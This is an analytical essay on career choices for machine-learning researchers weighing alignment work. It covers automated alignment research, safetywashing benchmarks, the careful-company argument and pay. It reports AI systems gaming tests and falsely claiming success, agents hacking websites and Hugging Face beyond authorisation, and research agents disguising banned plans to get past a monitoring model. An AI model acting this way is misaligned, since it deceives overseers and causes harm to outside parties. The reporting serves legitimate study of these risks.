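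Alignment researchers can sometimes turn a vague question into a measurable one. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a system much smarter than they are, so *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) tests a substitute, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. It measures how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers is closed when the strong model learns from the teacher instead. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that scores 81% after training on the teacher's flawed answers has recovered 21 of those points, or 70%. This gives the problem a definition, a measure and a baseline, though the result may not carry over to human teachers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using tasks that an expert can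 check easily and a non-expert can't. Researchers can treat the expert's verdict as the right answer and measure which methods help the non-expert reach it.

### Too early to work on

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 74 researchers described what they saw as the main misunderstandings behind concern about AI risk. Grace (2017) sorted and paraphrased their answers, and thought three of her categories amounted to one view. On this view, the impressive examples people see are a large part of what AI systems can do, every problem has to be very well specified, and nobody knows how to build general AI. Human-level AI is therefore "really unimaginably far" away. Someone who believes this will expect today's systems to be the wrong kind of machine for alignment research to study.

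Grace mostly deferred to the researchers on the state of the art, but suspected they were wrong about the source of the disagreement. It seemed to her that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, and so conclude that worried people must expect it soon. But someone could expect dangerous AI in forty years and think preparing for it will take thirty.

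The technical part of the 2016 view is less plausible now. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company merges into its codebase. Many of those interviewed in 2022 asked for examples of the problem in current systems, and such examples are now available.

Some of the clearest examples come from coding tasks designed to have no honest solution. According to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed the task. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates don't describe ordinary use. But the results fit the alignment-problem argument closely, since the designers wanted working code and the models pursued a passing test or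 the appearance of success.

AI agents have also gone far beyond what their developers authorised. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies. They describe 2026 as the year of the first real-world series of "bounded" loss-of-control incidents, which could do great damage but which people can still contain. All began with AI systems that companies were using internally, and the incidents involved all the leading AI companies.

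These cases are good evidence that the problem is not purely hypothetical, and they give researchers specific behavior to measure and reduce. They support the alignment-problem argument better than the instrumental-incentives argument, because cheating on a test or attacking a website is not the same as resisting shutdown. They also don't ease the worry that the problem is too hard. If models still cheat after extensive alignment training, a pessimist may reasonably take that as evidence that the training doesn't work.

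A researcher can accept every example above and still hold a narrower version of the "too early" doubt, suspecting that a method for stopping this kind of cheating will fail on a system that conceals it. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because their written reasoning tends to state their intentions.

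### Too hard for anyone

Duvenaud argued that nobody can fully succeed at alignment, because an AI system that serves people has to optimize what they really want, which it never observes. It has only their words and behaviour to go on, and people may be consistently wrong, may lie, or may be unable to articulate something very important to them. A system that always stops when told to can't do much beyond the obvious things to improve a person's life, but one that overrules people for their own good, as a parent might, has no guarantee of being right. Duvenaud saw no way around this. He also expected some people to find any possible future horrifying.

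He therefore called the practical research of the time "doomed", meaning it would not make systems as aligned as people would like. But he said the people doing it were "doing about the best thing that I can imagine people doing".

These opinions are compatible, because work can be worthwhile without leading to a complete solution. Security researchers prevent many break-ins even though nobody has made software perfectly secure. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, research that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% would achieve 10,000 of the one-in-a-million units in which Nadia and Tomas measured their work. Duvenaud himself said that some bad futures are worse than others.

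The lack of a solution so far does not show that none exists. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from inside the industry that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". But the September 2025 headcount found about 620 full-time technical staff working on the problem, so the lack of a solution is much weaker evidence than it would be if several hundred thousand people had worked on it for decades.

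More worryingly, partial progress may do harm. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". A company that trusts such evaluations may deploy a model it would otherwise have held back. The person who improved the model's score would then have made the world more dangerous, so their *s* would be negative.

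This is a serious objection to some alignment work, especially work that makes a model look better on a test without anyone knowing why. But the same failure gives researchers an unusually well-defined problem, because they know which model is misaligned and can measure whether a new evaluation detects it.

### Tractable, but not for me

Some researchers believe that others can make progress on alignment but doubt that they could do so themselves. Some interviewees who did not want to work on it felt too far from the research frontier. Duvenaud, describing his own career, called his area of machine learning "a really fun niche", where he could make satisfying technical developments without engineering on the scale of DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers with similar tastes may assume that useful alignment research needs a large company's computers and staff.

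Duvenaud also abandoned safety projects halfway because their results seemed too obvious to publish. Almost every time, someone else later wrote the same paper and it proved valuable. He regretted not finishing. He had clearly underrated the papers, but if other people wrote them anyway, his finishing first might have changed little, which is a different and better reason for a low *s*. He didn't stay out of alignment research, though. He co-authored *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a study of language models that tamper with their own rewards.

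His example shows that these doubts don't always keep people out of the field for good, but it doesn't show how often they do. He had thought about safety far more than most interviewees. Gates says in the discussion of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that most of them had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

Some alignment research is now cheap enough for a university group. Chen and colleagues worked mostly with open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each main experiment took about 30 minutes of training on a single high-end GPU. A researcher who can fine-tune a small language model can do such experiments.

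A researcher who finds the risk arguments plausible may still not know which experiment to do. A PhD student who talked with 100 to 200 academics about AI safety found it most helpful to suggest a specific option close to their own research, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning. But many of the academics were more interested in describing their existing topic as safety research than in changing it substantially. When they said "not for me", they may have been politely saying that they liked their present topic, more than judging their own ability.

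### Research by AI systems

A newer doubt is that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves, so anyone who retrains now will be competing with them. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, provide the most direct evidence. They asked AI agents to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else.

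Each run dealt with one failure. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train the model and send it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. A monitoring model read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

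The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes the root. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would average 0.6 but have a geometric mean of 0, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing one narrow test.

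The agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap for all ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each spent up to eight hours on a proposal, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the humans' figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. Claude's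 best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The agents also had the advantage of many more attempts. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A second experiment is more discouraging for human researchers, because the agents did no better in 30 runs that began from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own starting point.

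In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the 65% was measured with the same kind of simulated audit that Sonnet had been optimizing for, so it probably overstates how close the two versions were.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised a banned plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of these methods was among the results that Chen and colleagues reported, but their monitor may have missed other cheating.

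### The case against relying on automation

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. A company that wants to deploy a new model needs an overall estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. Making that estimate involves tasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about tomorrow's. If people train agents on these judgements, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

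Researchers also have to combine the evidence from different papers. To use invented numbers, suppose ten papers all suggest that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of doing so even if the model were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten would mislead is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead if it is false. The chance is then at least one in twenty. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden connections of this kind to be more common when copies of the same model, with the same training, write most of the papers.

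Human researchers make such mistakes too, and other sciences usually correct them by trying again. In alignment research, the correction might come only after a company has deployed a misaligned model. The agents' results on the ten failures don't refute this argument. Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks partly because people can check the results, and they say their findings may not generalize to research that is hard to supervise. The paper's title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that restriction.

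### Whether to switch now

For a researcher considering alignment, the main lesson from these experiments is to choose carefully which part of the field to enter. Inventing another training method for a failure that already has good benchmarks now looks like a poor reason to change careers. An agent can try hundreds of ideas and costs about $4 an hour to run, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

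Most of the remaining work is the kind that machine learning researchers find least attractive. It involves noticing failures that have no benchmark, building tests for them and judging what the results mean. Researchers who make a vague alignment question measurable also make it easier to automate. This has already happened with weak-to-strong supervision, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers. A newcomer may therefore do more good by working out how to measure a problem than by competing for the best score on it.

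Automation is also a weaker reason to stay in mainstream machine learning than it first appears, because it affects work there too. Tomas, the invented researcher who makes language models follow instructions, stayed because switching would have added only 2 units to his contribution, worth $100,000 each, at a private cost of $300,000. Suppose agents take over most of his present kind of work, so that he would contribute only 0.5 units by staying but still 4 by switching to hard-to-supervise safety work. The gain from switching is now worth $350,000 to him, more than the private cost, so he moves. If he had planned to work on benchmarked failures, where his contribution might have fallen to 1 unit, the gain would be worth only $50,000 and he should stay.

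Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, a partial switch to alignment research next month may be worth more than a complete switch that begins with a new degree. The companies may well be wrong about the date, in which case human researchers will be useful for longer. Wen and colleagues describe a field with "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them".

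If the companies are right, human work before the handover becomes more important, because each generation of agents would help judge whether the next is safe. There is plenty of this work to do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Using those 50 to estimate what the rest contain is a fairly ordinary statistical problem, and many machine learning researchers who have never thought themselves suited to alignment would know how to start on it.

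## The belief that mainstream work already helps

Some researchers find the risk arguments plausible and think progress is possible, but stay where they are because they believe their present work already helps. In the decision model, this belief raises *m*, the risk reduction they expect from staying in their current work.

People defend the belief in three main ways. Some argue that making a system reliable is the same task as making it safe, so ordinary development will solve alignment. Academics often argue that work on robustness, interpretability or verification contributes to safety even if it isn't called safety research. And some employees of AI companies think someone worried about AI risk does more good on a capabilities team at a careful company than outside it.

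### Reliability as safety

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that cleans houses. If its engineers reward the robot only for removing dust, it may throw away valuables that happen to be dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so the company must first find a better way to convey what the owner wants, which is an alignment problem. On this view, companies have to solve alignment in order to make money.

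Commercial AI development already includes some work on reliability. One developer who installs AI models in hospital radiology clinics describes having to build extra models that catch unusual images and check that each scan shows the right body part in the right orientation. The product would not work in the clinics without these checks, whatever the developer thinks about catastrophic risk.

The argument that commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe is good for failures that customers notice and will pay to avoid. But a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it will sell just as well as one that always behaves well. The incentive is also limited because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the catastrophe.

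Some failures also happen before any customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and targeted Hugging Face because it might host the solutions to the test. The models were pursuing a high score very effectively, and greater reliability, in the sense of completing tasks more often, would have made the attack more dangerous.

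### Academic work without the label

Around 2020, the researcher Gavin Leech made the best-known estimate of how much academics contribute to AI safety without calling it safety. People who worried about AI often described safety as almost totally neglected, because they counted only the few people at dedicated organisations and on company safety teams. Leech thought this count left out a great deal of relevant work in ordinary university departments.

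He began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

In this formula only, *C* is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes into the safety of present systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with present-day safety, and *SL* is the part of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. He also assumed that a unit of this academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

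This example applies the formula to a field of 90,000 people, using invented shares. Suppose 90% of the work is on capabilities and 5% of that helps with present-day safety. Another 5% of the work is directly on present-day safety, and a tenth of all present-day safety work carries over to the long-term problem. The share of work that helps with the long-term problem is then 0.45% + 0.5% = 0.95%, or 855 people. After the 80% discount, they count as 171 dedicated researchers. By one of the counts Leech used for comparison, about 110 researchers had published on safety in 2019.

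Leech similarly argued that academics contribute to AI safety at least on the same order as the dedicated field. He was confident that the contribution was notable, though not confident in any particular figure. He considered his estimate conservative because it left out industry, the best-known academic safety groups, and benefits such as senior academics' ability to train students and influence policy.

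Most critics accepted some overlap but wanted a larger discount. One thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work by value. If 110 dedicated researchers did that 70%, the 855 academics did as much as about 47 dedicated researchers would, which implies a discount of about 94%. Another would not have been surprised if working on a topic without the risk in mind removed 98% of the useful work, though he thought the loss might be only 10%.

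| Discount on academic work | Worth in dedicated researchers, in the example |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 770 |
| 80% (Leech's assumption) | 171 |
| 94% | 51 |
| 98% | 17 |

Other objections concerned particular fields. A critic working in medical AI thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions does very little to help people understand how the models work, because its main aim is to make users trust them. Another critic objected to verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, on the grounds that nobody has a specification to check programs against. Engineers can't yet formally define recognising a kitten, let alone not manipulating people. Objections like these are reasons to lower *SL*. Since *SL* multiplies both halves of the formula, the whole contribution is zero if nothing carries over from present systems to advanced ones.

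Even if Leech's estimate is right, it gives most academics no reason to stay in their current work. In the example, 90,000 people do the work of 171, so the total is large because the field is, and the average academic contributes about 0.2% as much as a dedicated researcher. If safety work would achieve 5 units, as it would for Nadia and Tomas, the average academic's *m* is about 0.01. Someone whose research falls entirely within the overlap has a better reason to stay, with an *m* of 1 after the 80% discount. That is still well below 5, though it could justify staying for a professor who would lose a lot by switching.

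Leech's formula also subtracts nothing for work that advances capabilities. He acknowledged in his notes that one more academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment, and a critic made this the main objection. The critic thought nearly all dedicated safety work helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream work is neutral or helps capabilities more.

### Measuring safety against capability

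All three defences of mainstream work therefore depend on whether a line of work improves safety more than capability. A project can remove risk by making systems safer and add risk by bringing more powerful systems closer, and *m* is the risk removed minus the risk added. Tomas, who makes language models follow instructions, put his *m* at 3 units. He might have counted 4 units for safety and subtracted 1 for speeding up the race. If he should have subtracted 5, his *m* is −1, and switching is worth 6 units to him, or $600,000, which is twice his private cost.

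In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely performance on safety benchmarks tracks general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their measure of general capability was the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this measure and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

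For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
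| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to break its rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

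About half of the benchmarks failed the test because their scores correlated highly with capability. A company could raise its score on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Most of the bias benchmarks passed, as did the jailbreak benchmarks. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

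The name of a research field is a poor guide to whether a project's results track general model performance. In computer vision, for example, work on either of two benchmarks could be described as robustness research. One uses natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. The other uses images that an attacker has altered slightly, and its correlation was −0.42.

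How closely calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

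These results affect the first two defences differently. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, ordinary development will probably deliver it, as the reliability argument predicts. But an academic who improves that property deserves little credit, because the next generation of models would have improved on it anyway. The negative correlations show that the reliability argument does not hold for every safety property. Ren and colleagues add that overall risk may rise even when most safety scores improve, because more capable models are more useful to someone building a weapon.

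The test compares different models, so it shows what tends to come with capability, not what a researcher's own project adds. A better check is to apply the project's method to a fixed model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues agree that this can isolate the method's effect, but say that researchers easily ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

The correlations may also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their work, says that TruthfulQA appeared less correlated with scale among weaker models, and that they expected sycophancy's correlation to change in the same way.

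### Later tests

Studies since 2024 mostly support the view that more capable models aren't automatically safer, but they disagree about whether the relationship is positive, negative or absent. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose harmful options, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to attack, and in four model families the larger models were less safe. It also notes that companies' safety training differs too much to compare, so a difference between models may reflect how much effort each developer put into safety.

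The strongest contrary result comes from *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer over many steps. More capable agents were generally safer, especially among commercial models. The comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, and the advantage may come partly from better safety training. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack.

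Part of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark which tests whether a model can tell if another agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when they averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly cleared the safe ones. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. They also found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when they tested 18. Such small samples are common in the field.

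*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. One version of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. If benchmarks with the same label disagree this much, a good result on one is weak evidence that a line of work reduces catastrophic risk.

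In the most recent models, gains in capability still don't seem to bring comparable gains in avoiding harm. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Within Google's Gemini family, a gain of about 0.6 points in capability came with a gain of at most 0.11 in avoiding harm.

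### The case of human feedback

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the technique Tomas works on, trains models to give the answers people prefer, and it made them both more obedient and more useful. Suppose a user asks for a program that deletes duplicate photos. One answer ignores the request, another sometimes deletes the originals too, and a third works and asks for confirmation first. People prefer the third, and training on that preference rewards obedience, caution and good programming together, without anyone having to separate them.

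Supporters of alignment research often reply that alignment is about whether people can direct a system, not about what it can do. This distinction makes sense in principle, since a capable model that ignores instructions is not aligned. But Ren and colleagues point out that people prefer smarter assistants, so training on their preferences also rewards capability.

Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, largely measure capability. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Some of the best base models, which have not yet been trained for chat, did better on MT-Bench than many chat models.

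That criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, but it doesn't show that RLHF did nothing for safety. A model that does what its user asks is easier to control than one that doesn't, even if the popular benchmarks can't separate this from general ability. The side effects are also mixed. Chat models had calibration errors about 11.5% larger than those of base models, so the extra training seems to have made them worse at estimating how likely they are to be right, though that training includes more than RLHF. RLHF may also contribute to sycophancy, since people like to hear that they are right, but it can't be the whole cause, because more capable models were more sycophantic even among base models, with a correlation of −0.66.

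The larger worry is that RLHF sped up AI development. If poor alignment was keeping capable but erratic models from becoming products, the researchers who developed RLHF helped remove that obstacle. They gave companies a more controllable system and a much stronger reason to build the next one. Whether that was good overall depends on how much the extra control is worth compared with the lost time, which benchmarks can't measure.

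RLHF is now standard practice, so if Tomas left, somebody else would soon be doing much the same work. His *m* is therefore probably close to zero, not 3. He could raise it without leaving his job by working on problems that don't lessen as models become more capable, such as sycophancy or jailbreaks.

### Capabilities work at a careful company

A researcher on a capabilities team can admit that the work brings dangerous systems closer and still think that leaving would make matters worse, because a less careful person might take the job or a less careful company might get ahead.

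In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder, so the letter had support beyond safety staff.

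The statement doesn't address whether its signers should stay in their jobs, and the comments the press reported are mostly about coordination. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if this is bad for humanity. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms for pacing AI themselves.

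The signers' main point, that no company can slow the race alone, helps explain why people who fear the race keep taking part in it. If one company would achieve little by stopping, one employee would achieve even less by leaving. But this shows only that staying does little harm. To prefer capabilities work to alignment research, a researcher also has to think staying does some good.

The letter from AI company employees calling for a slowdown is some evidence that staff can influence their companies without resigning. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably. However, leaders of both companies had also signed, so the response wasn't clearly a concession to staff. Safety researchers signed too, so taking part didn't require being on a capabilities team.

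Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, came to the opposite conclusion. When he announced his departure, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". His account of his Anthropic colleagues' reasoning closely resembles the careful-company argument. According to translations of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he said they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology first despite the risk.

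Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. This makes his objection stronger, because it applies even to a company that deserves its good reputation. However, his evidence about Anthropic is limited because he left after four months, before any of his shares vested. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives the impression that he spent three years there, but most of that time was at OpenAI.

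Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two men seem to agree about the danger but not about what to do. Because Hubinger does alignment research, his choice supports working at such a company but not working on capabilities there.

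People who make the careful-company argument often overlook this distinction. Consider Ines, an invented pretraining researcher. She thinks her influence inside the company removes 1 unit of risk, and that her technical work adds 4 units by speeding up the race. If a replacement would do 90% as much, only 0.4 of those 4 units are due to her, and her *m* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If she is so good that a replacement would do only half as much, 2 units are due to her, and her *m* is 1 − 2 = −1. The excuse that someone else would do the work is therefore weakest for the most talented researchers, whom companies most want to keep.

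In either case, Ines could move to the same company's safety team, where she would probably keep much of her influence and would stop adding to the race. Her best reply is that managers listen most to the people who build the main product, and that a safety team can't study the most advanced models unless its company has them. Both points are plausible, but the second is a reason for the company to have capabilities researchers. It justifies Ines being one of them only if she would be hard to replace, in which case her work also speeds up the race more.

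Coxon didn't switch to alignment research either. Stanciuc reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, which makes sense for someone who thinks his work does harm and doubts that safety work inside the race would help. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions", which they can do while keeping their jobs.

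Employees can also influence a company by leaving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Few employees will have that much influence by staying. But most resignations attract no attention, and the effect would probably fade if resignations became common.

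### A belief that suits the believer

The obvious objection to all three defences is that they are convenient, since they let a researcher keep the same colleagues, topic and salary. The PhD student who found many academics keen to relabel their existing topics as safety research admitted he had once rationalised his own work the same way. Ren and colleagues describe similar pressures on organisations, which can use a safety label to help with grant applications and public relations.

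A convenient belief can be true. Doctors have a financial interest in believing that medicine works, and it often does. But convenience makes a researcher's own testimony less informative. Suppose half of all researchers in some field reduce the risk, and that 90% of those who reduce it claim to, as do 80% of those who don't. Hearing a researcher make the claim then raises the probability that it is true only from 50% to 53%, so the claim needs support from something other than the researcher's own word.

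The same applies to people in dedicated safety organisations, who have an interest in believing that outside research is worth very little. Leech's 80% discount and his critics' larger ones were all guesses, and a person's employer could easily affect which guess seems reasonable.

A researcher can make the claim easier to check by saying in advance what would disprove it. Someone who works on robustness could name a safety measure, apply their method to a fixed model, and report how safety and capability changed. If capability improved and safety didn't, they would have good reason to lower their *m*. Ines can't run an experiment like that, but she could write down which company decisions she expects to influence over the next year and check afterwards whether she did.

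## Pay and professional standing

Moving to safety work can cost a researcher most of their income or none of it, depending on which job they leave and which they take. The loss is largest for someone who leaves a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable AI models, for a government job. Someone who moves to the safety team at the same company may lose nothing, and a junior university researcher may earn more.

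### Pay in five kinds of workplace

Job advertisements are the best public source on differences in pay, though they give a salary range for each post rather than what a particular person earns.

In late 2026, OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* listed a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 on a capabilities team in San Francisco that works on reinforcement learning (RL). Its posting for the alignment team, *Researcher, Alignment*, listed $295,000 to $500,000. Both jobs also come with equity, but OpenAI doesn't state how much.

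METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, pays similar salaries. METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, from the first half of 2026, listed $286,000 to $503,000 for research staff. In April 2025, METR was advertising a research post at $158,000 to $276,000, so both ends of its range have since risen by about 80%, unless the two posts differed in seniority. Not every nonprofit pays this much. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a small AI safety nonprofit, earned $323,000 in 2024, according to Lucidodata, which publishes data from US tax filings. That salary is near the bottom of OpenAI's range for an ordinary research post.

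Governments pay far less. The UK AI Security Institute's job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 across all levels. The institute expects most successful candidates to start at £85,000 to £95,000. It also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. That comes to about £12,800 a year at this level, where almost half of the salary is a technical allowance that doesn't count as base.

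The nearest figures for academic pay come from the Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which hires research associates on the same kind of fixed-term contract as universities do. Research associates are usually a few years past their PhD. In August 2026 the institute offered them £45,505 to £51,465, and senior associates £57,000 to £58,482. A permanent post in AI research there paid £96,000 to £115,000.

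| Workplace | Date | Salary | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, capabilities team | Late 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes, value not stated |
| OpenAI, alignment team | Late 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes, value not stated |
| METR, research staff | First half of 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | None |
| AI Security Institute, usual level | June 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 | None |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | August 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | None |

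The differences between the first three rows and the last two are too large to be explained by San Francisco's high cost of living or by differences in seniority between the posts.

The table also doesn't show the main difference in pay between a company and a nonprofit, which is that a nonprofit has no shares to give. Suppose a researcher at a frontier company earns $400,000 a year in salary and another $400,000 in shares. If METR matches her salary, she loses half her income. If she joins the AI Security Institute on £95,000, which is about $128,000 at $1.35 to the pound, she loses 84% of it. These numbers are invented, and a private company's shares may be hard to sell or end up worth much less. For many company researchers, though, equity is probably the largest part of what they would give up.

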